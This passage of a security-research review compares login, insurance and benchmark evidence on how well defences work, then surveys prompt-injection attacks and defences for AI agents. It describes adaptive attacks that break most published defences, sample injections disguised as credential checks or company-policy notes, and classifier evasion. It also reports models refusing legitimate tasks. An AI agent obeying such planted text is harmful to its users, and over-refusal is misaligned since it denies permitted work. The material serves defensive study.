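| Small | 5% (1 of 20) | 10% (8 of 80) |
| All | 17% (17 of 100) | 16% (16 of 100) |

Across all 200 companies, those with the control suffer slightly more breaches because most of them are large and attract more attacks. Woods and Böhme found that a company's level of security does help explain whether it suffers a breach once studies account for the threat it faces and how exposed it is. The result is clearer when a study uses several indicators of security instead of one. Studies can adjust only for differences that researchers can observe, and a company's attractiveness to attackers is difficult to observe.

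### Claims that no observation can refute

Better data would help with these obstacles, but Herley describes one that it cannot remove. To refute the claim that a control is necessary for security, a critic would have to find a secure system that lacks it. But nobody can observe that a system is secure, because one that has gone years without a breach could still be breached later. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident, but that doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure.

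One successful attack refutes a claim that a control is sufficient, so new attacks can always justify adding a control, but no observation can justify removing one. Herley argues that useless measures pile up as a result, and that nobody can rank them. Following the advice to choose a different random password for each of 100 accounts would require users to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi.

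The more modest claim that a control improves security can be just as hard to refute. If companies with and without the control fare equally well, its supporters can reply, perhaps correctly, that it is a backup that matters only when other defenses fail, that attackers found an easier way in, or that the attack was too rare for the study to detect a difference.

Mathematical proof doesn't solve the problem either, because a proof that a system is secure depends on assumptions about what attackers can and cannot do. If attackers can do more than the proof assumes, a successful attack will eventually reveal the mistake. But no observation will reveal that they can do less, so the owner may keep paying for an unnecessary defence.

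Herley's remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which a control should make an observable difference. An experiment could disprove the claim "If an attacker makes 100 attempts to steal this agent's key, a sandbox will at least halve the chance of success," but none could disprove "An AI agent needs a sandbox to be secure." The conditions have to be precise because supporters of a control can otherwise always say that a "sufficiently motivated attacker" has not yet turned up.

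Some researchers have called for security research to become more scientific, but Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, found little agreement on what that would mean. Researchers can state a testable condition without settling that question.

### Login records at Google and Microsoft

Two studies of login security largely met this standard. One of them, *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler et al., 2019), used Google's records to examine 14 kinds of login challenge and more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack accounts. Google issues a challenge when a login looks suspicious, asking for more proof of identity, such as a tap on the user's phone or the answer to a personal question.

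Challenges that relied on a device stopped all automated attempts and more than 94% of those that began with phishing, in which an attacker tricks the user into giving up a password. Challenges based on the user's knowledge stopped 73% of automated attempts but, in the worst case, only 10% of phishing attempts, since a phisher can ask for the answer along with the password. According to Google's summary of the research, codes sent by text message stopped 100% of automated bots, 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted attacks.

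The researchers also measured how the challenges affected a sample of 1.2 million legitimate users. About 52% failed to sign in when challenged, although 97% got into their accounts within a short time. This corresponds to measuring an AI agent's utility alongside its attack success rate.

In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) studied business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Reviewers examined accounts by hand to decide whether attackers had broken in. The researchers then estimated the total number of compromised accounts with the benchmark-multiplier method, which epidemiologists use to estimate the size of hidden populations. The method scales up a known count using an estimate of the share of cases it covers.

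In one study, multi-factor authentication (MFA) reduced the risk of compromise by 99.22% overall and by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had already leaked. More than 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure during the study, but that figure alone is weak evidence of MFA's effect, because most accounts without MFA also stay secure in any given period.

Several conditions made these studies possible. Both companies run the login systems they studied, so their records include failed attempts. Password attacks are extremely common, which gave the researchers large samples. The outcome was also specific enough to check, since someone other than the owner either got into the account or did not. Google was able to separate types of attacker more than Microsoft could, which partly addresses the problem of adaptation. An account owner who expects targeted attacks can use the 76% figure instead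 of an average that mostly reflects attacks by bots.

Neither study was a randomised experiment. Organisations that turn on MFA may be more careful in other ways, which would make MFA look more effective than it is. Both companies could also count only the attacks they recognised. An attacker who steals an open session never faces the login check.

### What insurance data adds

Insurers ask customers about their security before selling them a policy, so they can compare the answers with later claims, which cover many kinds of attack. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, did this in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023). Companies that hardened their systems, for example by switching off unnecessary functions, were 5.58 times less likely to suffer an incident (a reduction of about 82%). Those that used multi-factor authentication throughout the organisation were only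 1.4 times less likely (about 29%).

Microsoft's 99% and Marsh McLennan's 29% both concern MFA, but Microsoft's figure is for one account, while a company has many accounts and many other ways in. An attacker who fails at a protected login can look for an unpatched server or an old account without MFA. Marsh McLennan's figure also depends on customers' descriptions of their own security, and companies that use MFA may attract more attacks.

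*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024), a review of studies on how well security controls work, reached a similar conclusion about MFA: it protects individual accounts, but patchy use across an organisation undermines it. The review found that the most consistently effective measures were reducing the number of systems exposed to the internet and installing updates quickly. How well a company implemented a control mattered more than whether it had the control, so yes-or-no data can hide most of the effect.

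Insurance records leave out uninsured companies, incidents that nobody noticed and losses too small to claim for. They also contain few failed attacks, so they can show which companies suffered losses but not how often a particular defence stopped an attack.

### What changes with AI agents

A tester can copy an AI agent, along with its tools and files, and attack each copy from the same starting point. The tester makes every attempt, so none go uncounted. The tester can also log every tool call and check afterwards whether the key left the system, which comes close to providing the all-seeing observer. Some breaches may still go unnoticed if the logs or the rules for judging success are incomplete.

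Testing copies of an AI agent also avoids the problem of self-selection. Few companies would let researchers decide at random which of their offices get a firewall, but a tester can assign a sandbox to copies at random, or run the same attacks with and without it. The two groups then do not differ in size, wealth or attractiveness to attackers.

Rare successful attacks also become easier to study. If an attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, then by the same calculation as before, detecting a protection that stops 99% of successes takes about 80,000 attempts in each group, and detecting one that stops half takes about 470,000. A computer can run tests this large without waiting years for real victims. The attempts have to be varied enough to count as separate evidence, because repeating one attack 80,000 times reveals little about any other attack.

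Attackers can still adapt, and having many copies of the same agent helps them. Anyone who can buy access to the agent can practise attacking it in private, as Bellovin feared for software in general. An attack that works reliably on one copy may work on every company that uses the same model and harness. Developers also replace models every few months, so a measured success rate can go out of date before an insurer has collected a year of claims. A fixed rule in a sandbox may last longer, as long as nobody changes the code or the policy behind it.

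The gap between Microsoft's and Marsh McLennan's figures is also likely to reappear. A defense could cut successful attacks by 99% in a test of injected web pages but reduce a company's losses far less if attackers can switch to email, a corrupted software package or an unsuspecting employee.

Tests on copies also can't show how many real attack campaigns there are or how much damage each successful one does. A company could estimate the number of campaigns by counting the planted instructions its agents encounter in real use, as Google counts attempts to hijack accounts, but it would miss any it didn't recognise. The damage varies between companies.

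## How much does model-level protection reduce attack success?

The effect of model-level protection on attack success depends heavily on the attacker. On one benchmark of agent tasks, the training method Meta-SecAlign cut the success of fixed attacks by 92% but the success of adaptive attacks by only 3%. A newer method, SecPO, cut the success of adaptive attacks by 89% on the same benchmark.

### Training on planted instructions

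Like StruQ, *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on text that the harness has labelled as trusted or untrusted. Its training examples come from an ordinary collection of instructions with no agent tasks. In one example, the user asks for a recipe for a named dish, and the data contains the word "Omelette" followed by an injected question about the origins of yoga. Each example comes with a good response (here, the recipe) and a bad one (an answer about yoga). The undefended model writes the good response from the task without the injection, and the bad one from the injected question alone.

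The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(good | x) / π₀(good | x)] − β log [π(bad | x) / π₀(bad | x)] )

Here x is the input with the injection, π(good | x) is the probability that the model in training gives the good response, and π₀ is that probability for the undefended model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. The loss falls as training makes the good response more likely and the bad one less likely.

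Small choices in the training data have large effects. An earlier version of the method, SecAlign, always put the injection at the end of the data in each training example, and models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in an agent is often the user's own request. When trained this way, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B completed 15.5% of the legitimate tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated work with email, files, travel bookings and bank accounts. It completed 84.5% when about half of the injections were moved to the beginning. The ASR was 0% for the first version and 1.9% for the second, so comparing ASRs alone would have favoured an agent that often returned an empty answer.

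The finished Meta-SecAlign model reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of fixed attacks on AgentDojo to 1.9%, from 14.7% for the undefended model. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of agents with tools, the ASR fell from 53.8% to 0.5%. The share of legitimate web browsing tasks completed fell from 62.2% to 59.5%.

### When the attacker adapts

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published attacks on 12 defences, including Meta-SecAlign, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025). The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

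The study used four families of adaptive attack, each of which repeats a cycle of proposing an attack, scoring the result and improving on the best attempts. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose which words to change. Reinforcement learning attacks train a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they work. Search-based attacks keep a pool of candidate injections and ask a language model to improve the promising ones. The human attacks came from an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

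| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 98% |
| Training | StruQ | 100% |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Classifier | PromptGuard | 94% |
| Classifier | Protect AI | 90% |
| Classifier | Model Armor | 90% |
| Classifier | PIGuard | 71% |

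The figures for classifiers and for the first two prompting defences come from agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Spotlighting marks text with special symbols to show the model which parts to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. The successful attacks usually presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete first, such as a credential check, rather than as a competing request, so reminding the agent of the user's task didn't help. Against the trained models, most of the successful attacks imitated messages from the system.

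The other two defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a test that is meant to be hidden from the attacker. The attacks got past Data Sentinel in every case. They beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about how it worked and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank the defences. They tested each defence with the attack they thought most likely to work, usually on the benchmark the defence's developers had chosen. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model printed a particular phrase, whereas an attack on Meta-SecAlign had to make an agent carry out the attacker's task. RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, so the attacker in those tests was the user.

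The underlying model also made a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini had an ASR of 75% with no added defence, which was lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's ASR with any added defence except PIGuard. Spotlighting lowered GPT-5 Mini's ASR to 47% but barely affected Gemini's, which was 100% without it.

An ASR of 96% here means that at least one injection worked in 96% of the 80 scenarios, with the search-based attacker allowed up to 800 attempts at each. The first success took a median of 14 attempts against the undefended Llama model and 37 against Meta-SecAlign, which is based on the same model. If each failed attempt had a 5% chance of exposing the attacker, one who needed 14 attempts would have a 51% chance of staying undetected, compared with 16% for one who needed 37. The training therefore gives some protection where defenders can see failed attempts, but much less against an attacker who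 can practise on a private copy of the model.

### Training against stronger attacks

Earlier research on image recognition found that training on weak, ready-made attacks gives little protection against adaptive ones. Searching for new attacks throughout training, a method called adversarial training, worked better. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied adversarial training to prompt injection and also changed the loss.

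Training starts with 19,157 examples of the same kind as Meta-SecAlign's. For each one, an attacking model proposes eight versions of the injection, the model in training responds to them, and a judging model scores how well each version worked. The attacking model uses the scores to refine its proposals. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the strongest injection goes into the training data. In one example, the user asks for a program that finds prime numbers, and the injection is a claim that a validation check also requires an anagram of the word "fire".

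The new loss addresses a conflict in DPO. DPO discourages the trained model from drifting too far from the undefended one, which protects its general abilities. But it does this on inputs that contain injections, where the undefended model tends to obey the attacker. An ideal model would respond to an injected input as if the injection weren't there, and to a clean input exactly as the undefended model does. Its response to an injected input would therefore match the undefended model's response to the clean version:

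π_ideal(response | injected input) = π₀(response | clean input)

The developers have the clean version of every training example, so they can calculate the right-hand side even though no ideal model exists. SecPO's loss is the DPO formula with π₀(good | clean input) and π₀(bad | clean input) in the denominators. This puts more weight on the examples where the injection most influenced the undefended model.

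Chen, Peng and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B this way, reusing injections their search had found against a smaller Llama model. They then attacked it on the 80 AgentDojo scenarios from *The Attacker Moves Second*, using a reproduction of that paper's search-based attack.

| Qwen3.6-27B on AgentDojo | No training against injection | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks completed | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
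| ASR, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| ASR, up to 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

On a separate benchmark of simple instructions, the adaptive attacker's success rate was 93.7% against Meta-SecAlign. Adding adversarial training lowered it to 60.9%, and also changing the loss lowered it to 13.3%. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with the new loss on the old, weak attacks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

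The protection also carried over to attacks that the training hadn't covered. DTaP is a collection of fixed but strong attacks on realistic agent tasks. On the 1,838 attacks the researchers used, the ASR was 50.8% without training, 45.9% with Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% with SecPO. When attackers wrote instructions on images instead of in text, none of three kinds of attack succeeded against SecPO, even with 1,600 attempts. The SecPO-trained model could still act on what it read. On AgentDyn, a benchmark where agents must change their plans in response to new information, it completed 43 of 60 tasks, the same number as before training.

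### The case for relying on a model alone

Chen, Peng and colleagues argue from these results that a model alone can be very robust, which weakens the claim that "you cannot rely on a model to be secure". They also point out that sandboxes people thought were secure have failed. They still recommend several layers of defence, since none is perfect.

The AgentDojo result is strong evidence that a trained model can withstand a persistent attacker. About 91% of scenarios survived 800 attempts. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, that many attempts would have broken nearly all of them unless the chance of success per attempt was tiny. A trained model can therefore hold up over many attempts, much like a sandbox that blocks certain goals, although nobody can be sure it would hold for 8,000.

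However, the 8.8% figure represents seven successes in 80 scenarios, which is consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 17%. The AgentDojo tests also repeated the user's request after the outside text, so the model had some help from a defensive prompt. And the adaptive attackers were automated. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, automated search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and people attempted, while people collectively succeeded in all of them.

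The method also assumes that the harness correctly labels every piece of text as trusted or untrusted. This is easy for a page from the open web but harder for a README in a coding assistant's repository, which may have been written by a colleague or a stranger. A model that followed instructions in data only when they fitted the user's request would handle such cases better, but Chen, Peng and colleagues consider building one an open problem.

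The attacks that still worked mostly resembled social engineering. In one, the user asked the agent to repair a software environment, and a README said that the tests would pass only if the agent also created and ran an extra file that used MD5, a weak hash function. The agent did both. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong. An attacker who wanted the coding assistant's deployment key would similarly present transferring the key as part of the repair.

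Training also raised the median cost of a successful adaptive attack on AgentDojo from $2.56 to $13.20. The increase might discourage someone attacking thousands of low-value targets, but it would hardly matter to an attacker who expects to gain $100,000 from a stolen key.

### Newer commercial models

Some commercial models have become much harder to attack since October 2025. With 800 attempts per scenario, the search-based attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 86% of AgentDojo scenarios. *SecPO* reports a success rate of 11.3% for GPT-5.5. Reasoning may explain part of the difference, because GPT-5.2 ran without it and GPT-5.5 ran with it set to medium. Attack success fell less for Google's models, from 100% for Gemini 3 Pro to 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

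Testing only with fixed attacks can miss much of a model's remaining weakness. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven fixed injection templates had an attack success rate of 1.5% on AgentDojo against Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0% against the larger Claude Opus 4.7. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, a combination of automated attacks and human attackers found a successful attack in 97.6% of cases against Haiku 4.5 and 14.3% against Opus 4.7. The two tests used different tasks, and in the second test Haiku 4.5 had a prompt that encouraged it to act independently, but the fixed templates still showed far less difference between the models.

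Attack success rates also vary with the kind of work an agent does. GPT-5.5 resisted most attacks on AgentDojo, but the adaptive attacker in the BrowseSafe++ tests got past it in 65% of browsing tasks within 64 attempts. VentureBeat reported from Claude Opus 4.6's system card, the developer's published test results, that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a coding environment. In computer use, where the agent operates a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, gives comparable single-attempt figures for two other models.

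| Model | Setting | Attempts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Computer use | 1 | 12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use | 1 | 0.43% |

A company that used Opus 4.6 to operate a desktop would need a great deal of further protection, though it might conclude from the coding result alone that it needed none. The added safeguards reduced the risk in desktop use by only 27% at 200 attempts. The last two figures for Opus 4.6 in the table match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, so the test may have been small.

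Anthropic's later models resisted attacks better, though not every release improved on the one before. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, analysed the system card for Claude Fable 5 and reports attack success rates in coding of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 adaptive attempts per scenario. The older Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0%, so the higher rate for Opus 4.8 probably reflects a harder test. Anthropic places Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in both coding and computer use, so at least one earlier model was more resistant than Mythos 5 in each.

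The best published browser result is for Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of browser attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. In a more general test by Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks against Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

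Differences between developers are larger than differences between recent Claude models. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports results from another benchmark, which covered 14 models. Mythos Preview had an ASR of 0.6% after one attempt and 4.8% after 100, while the weakest model, one of Google's Gemini series, had an ASR of 75.6% after 100. If every attempt on Mythos Preview had had the same 0.6% chance, 100 attempts would have succeeded about 45% of the time. Mythos Preview must therefore have been far more resistant in most scenarios than the average suggests.

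### Classifiers and false alarms

An injection classifier has two error rates. Its detection rate is the share of malicious documents it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless documents it flags. How often an alarm is real also depends on the base rate, the share of all documents that are malicious:

share of alarms that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

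Suppose an agent reads a million documents, 100 of which are malicious. A classifier with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 99 of the malicious documents but also flags 9,999 harmless ones. Only about one in 100 of the documents it flags is malicious.

Catching more of the malicious documents would hardly change this. A classifier that caught all 100 would still raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. If the classifier had GPT-6 Astra's false-alarm rate of about 14% in the BrowseSafe++ tests, only about one alarm in 1,400 would be real, even if it caught every malicious document.

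How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If the harness blocks every flagged document, it removes 99% of the malicious documents and 1% of the harmless ones, which may be a good tradeoff. If a person reviews each alarm, they will see about 100 false alarms for every real one and will probably stop looking carefully. Claude Code's warnings limit the harm from false alarms but leave the final decision to the model.

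The 99% in this example also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, and it learned to write injections that looked like routine office notes. In one, it claimed that company policy required the agent to delete a temporary file after rescheduling a meeting. A classifier without access to the company's real policies can't easily detect that such a note is false. A real attacker may not see confidence scores, but people in the contest also got past the classifiers, and combining several classifiers didn't stop the attacks.

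The classifiers that blocked the most attacks also reduced utility the most. Without a classifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks. With PIGuard it completed 39%, and its ASR fell from 100% to 71%. An agent that refused a random 47% of tasks, always the same ones, would have lost as much utility and cut its ASR to about 53%. PromptGuard reduced utility by only two percentage points, but the ASR was still 94%.

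Commercial safeguards can do much better than this. Anthropic tested four Claude models in a browser against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. An early set of safeguards cut the ASR by 5% to 22%, depending on the model, and an improved set cut it by 80% to 86%. For Opus 4.5, the ASR was 8.0% with the model alone, 7.6% with the early safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. Sonnet 4.5 with the improved safeguards had an ASR of 1.9%, well below that of Opus 4.5 without them. These figures cover each set of safeguards as a whole, so they don't isolate the effect of a classifier.

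### Refusing malicious users

Developers rely on refusal training to defend against malicious users. They typically fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, along with similar-looking harmless requests that should be answered. Agents make this defense harder because a user can divide a harmful task into steps that each look harmless.

*Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, an article on Anthropic's safety tests, reports how often models refused malicious computer-use tasks with no additional safeguards in place. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each refused about 88% of these tasks, Sonnet 4.5 refused 86% and Haiku 4.5 refused 78%.

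These rates don't directly measure how much refusal training reduces risk, because that would require testing the same model without the training. For Opus 4.6, the training would have removed 88% of the risk if the model would otherwise have refused nothing, and less if it would have refused some of the tasks anyway. The rates also provide little information about users who rephrase a request after a refusal. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to attack Circuit Breakers, a training method that interrupts a model when it starts to produce harmful output, and the attack succeeded on every jailbreak target. They tested it on harmful text answers, though, and an agent also has to complete the harmful task.

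Stronger refusal can make an agent less useful. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. Despite its resistance to injection, Opus 5 completed only 70.0% of the AgentDyn tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. Chen, Peng and colleagues found that excessive refusals accounted for much of the shortfall.

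Refusal training may also reduce the number of attacks, since adaptive attackers use language models to write their injections. The same researchers found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to help write them, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still helped, so for now attackers can switch to one of those.

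## How much does checking tool calls and data flows reduce attack success?

Checking every tool call or data flow can bring attack success close to zero, but it sometimes prevents agents from completing many legitimate tasks. In a 2026 test on AgentDojo, an adaptive attacker succeeded less than 8% of the time against two such designs, CaMeL and Progent, with all five models tested. Agents using CaMeL also completed between 32% and 61% fewer legitimate tasks than undefended agents.

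### A plan that outside text cannot add to

Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that divides the agent's work between two models. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that specifies which tools to call. A quarantined model extracts information from outside text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the calls.

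The interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it, and these labels stay with the value. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of such agents, an address that the quarantined model extracts from an untrusted email remains untrusted. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. One policy lets an agent change a password only if the new password came from a trusted source.

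Suppose the coding assistant has separate tools for reading the build log, fetching web pages, editing files, running the build and publishing a release. The developer asks it to fix the failing build. The planning model writes a program that reads the log, fetches a page about the error, has the quarantined model extract the package version that fixes it, edits the configuration and runs the build again. The planted instruction to send the deployment key reaches only the quarantined model. Even if that model obeys, it can only return a wrong value instead of the version number. The program has no step that sends the key, and the page's text cannot add one.

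The labels matter when the plan is legitimate but an attacker supplies the data. If the developer had asked the assistant to publish the repaired package to the server named in the documentation, an attacker could change the address there without changing the plan. A policy that accepts addresses only from trusted sources would deny the call to publish.

### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) keeps the ordinary agent loop and puts a rule-based checker between the agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions, such as a particular recipient. Forbidding rules take priority, and the checker blocks any call that matches no rule. After a block, the agent gets an error message with the reason and a reminder of the user's task, so it can carry on.

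A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside text. For the failing build, the rules might let the assistant read the log and project files, fetch pages, edit the configuration and run the build. If the assistant follows the planted instruction and tries to send the key, the checker blocks the call because no rule allows it.

The rules may have to change as the agent works. If the log reveals a missing package, for example, the assistant needs permission to install it. The policy-writing model first decides whether a tool call could require new rules, without seeing the call's result. If so, it reads the result, which may contain an attacker's text, and proposes an update. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all hold together, then compares the two sets of rules. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that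 policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An update that would allow anything the old rules blocked counts as an expansion and needs approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text can lead Progent's updates to relax its restrictions. The solver catches every such attempt, but the protection then depends on whoever approves expansions. If the planted page leads the policy-writing model to propose a rule allowing access to the attacker's server, the key is safe only if the approver rejects it.

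### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. It pairs each task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gives 629 security cases. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the attacker wants it to send money elsewhere. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts, inboxes and files to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacked the agent might also hijack the judge.

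AgentDojo's utility figures come from runs without an attack. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), so figures from different papers may not cover the same cases.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the ASR on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and maintained utility. Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore never blocked anything, so the 1.0% measures how well GPT-4o wrote the rules, even after reading attackers' text, and does not test the solver's guarantee. The ASR was 2.5% when the first set of rules stayed fixed, and 0% when a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few updates to check.

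Those attacks were fixed in advance. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model to rewrite each injection over six rounds, giving the model only the success rate of each version. The study ran 389 cases from three of AgentDojo's four settings.

| Agent's model | ASR, no defence | ASR, Progent | ASR, CaMeL | Utility, no defence | Utility, Progent | Utility, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
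| GPT-4o mini | 52.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% |

CaMeL protects an agent much better than refusing tasks at random would for the same loss of utility. With GPT-4o mini, it kept 39% of the utility. Refusing a random 61% of tasks would have lost as much utility and left the ASR at about 21%. Rewriting the injections barely helped the attacker against CaMeL, whose ASR was between 0% and 1.8% for the fixed attacks as well. But for two of the five models, Progent protected at least as well as CaMeL and kept far more utility.

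The attacker in this test was fairly weak. Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of only 1.8% with no defence, whereas the stronger attackers in *Render Before Reading* succeeded against it in almost every banking case. Against attackers that strong, either design could prevent many more successful attacks than the table shows. Progent's own ASR could also rise, because Ma and colleagues optimised their injections against a cheaper policy-writing model than the one in the final test.

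Nikolaou and colleagues' results help explain CaMeL's loss of utility. They ran it with Haiku 4.5 on all 97 tasks, with no attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 others, the plan didn't do what the user had asked, which a better planning model might fix. The policies blocked the remaining 26, all of them false alarms.

### Tasks that need a new plan

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. A defence can therefore score well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its first plan. AgentDyn's own 60 tasks, which cover shopping, GitHub projects and daily life, all require replanning. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from an outside source that the agent has to follow, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. Fixing a build is often similar, because the agent has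 to read the log to find out what to do.

CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of four models, and no attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues attribute the failed tasks to CaMeL's fixed plan. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it needs extensive policies for each setting, so missing policies could also have contributed.

Progent can update its rules, but it also completed far fewer tasks. With GPT-4o, the share completed fell from 53.3% to 6.7%, while the ASR fell from 37.8% to 1.7%. Li and colleagues found that the policy-writing model struggled to assign the right permissions when there were many tools. Its mistakes built up over long tasks until the checker blocked almost every useful tool.

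In Ma and colleagues' run with GPT-4o mini, Progent again cut utility to 6.7%, this time from 46.7%. It reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 51.1% to 15.2%, but refusing tasks at random until utility fell to 6.7% would have reduced it to about 7%. In this test, Progent reduced utility by a larger proportion than it reduced attack success.

A newer design, ROPE, shows that checking data flows doesn't have to reduce utility this much. Developed by some of the researchers behind *AutoDojo*, it blocks a sensitive tool call when an important argument came from untrusted content, without fixing the plan in advance. With GPT-4o mini on AgentDyn, it completed 43.3% of tasks and cut the adaptive ASR from 59.1% to 2.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, utility fell more, from 36.7% to 25.0%. Independent tests with stronger attackers would be more convincing, but these results suggest that much of CaMeL's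 loss of utility comes from its fixed plan.

### What the guarantees cover

If CaMeL's policies are right and its interpreter works, outside text cannot add a step to the plan, and no value can reach a tool if the policy forbids it. If the plan branches on something the agent reads, an attacker may be able to choose which branch runs, but only from the branches the planning model wrote. Progent guarantees that no tool call outside the current rules takes effect and that the rules never widen without approval. An attack can still do harm in several ways despite both guarantees.

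The policy may be wrong. On ASB, another benchmark of agents with tools, Progent cut the ASR from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks succeeded because the model that wrote the policy allowed attackers' tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules brought the ASR to 0%.

A policy that checks each call separately can also miss a dangerous sequence. The coding assistant might be allowed to run tests and publish a release, yet cause harm by publishing before the tests pass. CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it on seven unsafe plans for an assistant that responds to security alerts, including one that disconnected a computer from the network without approval. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose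 rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so this result doesn't show how often such failures happen in practice.

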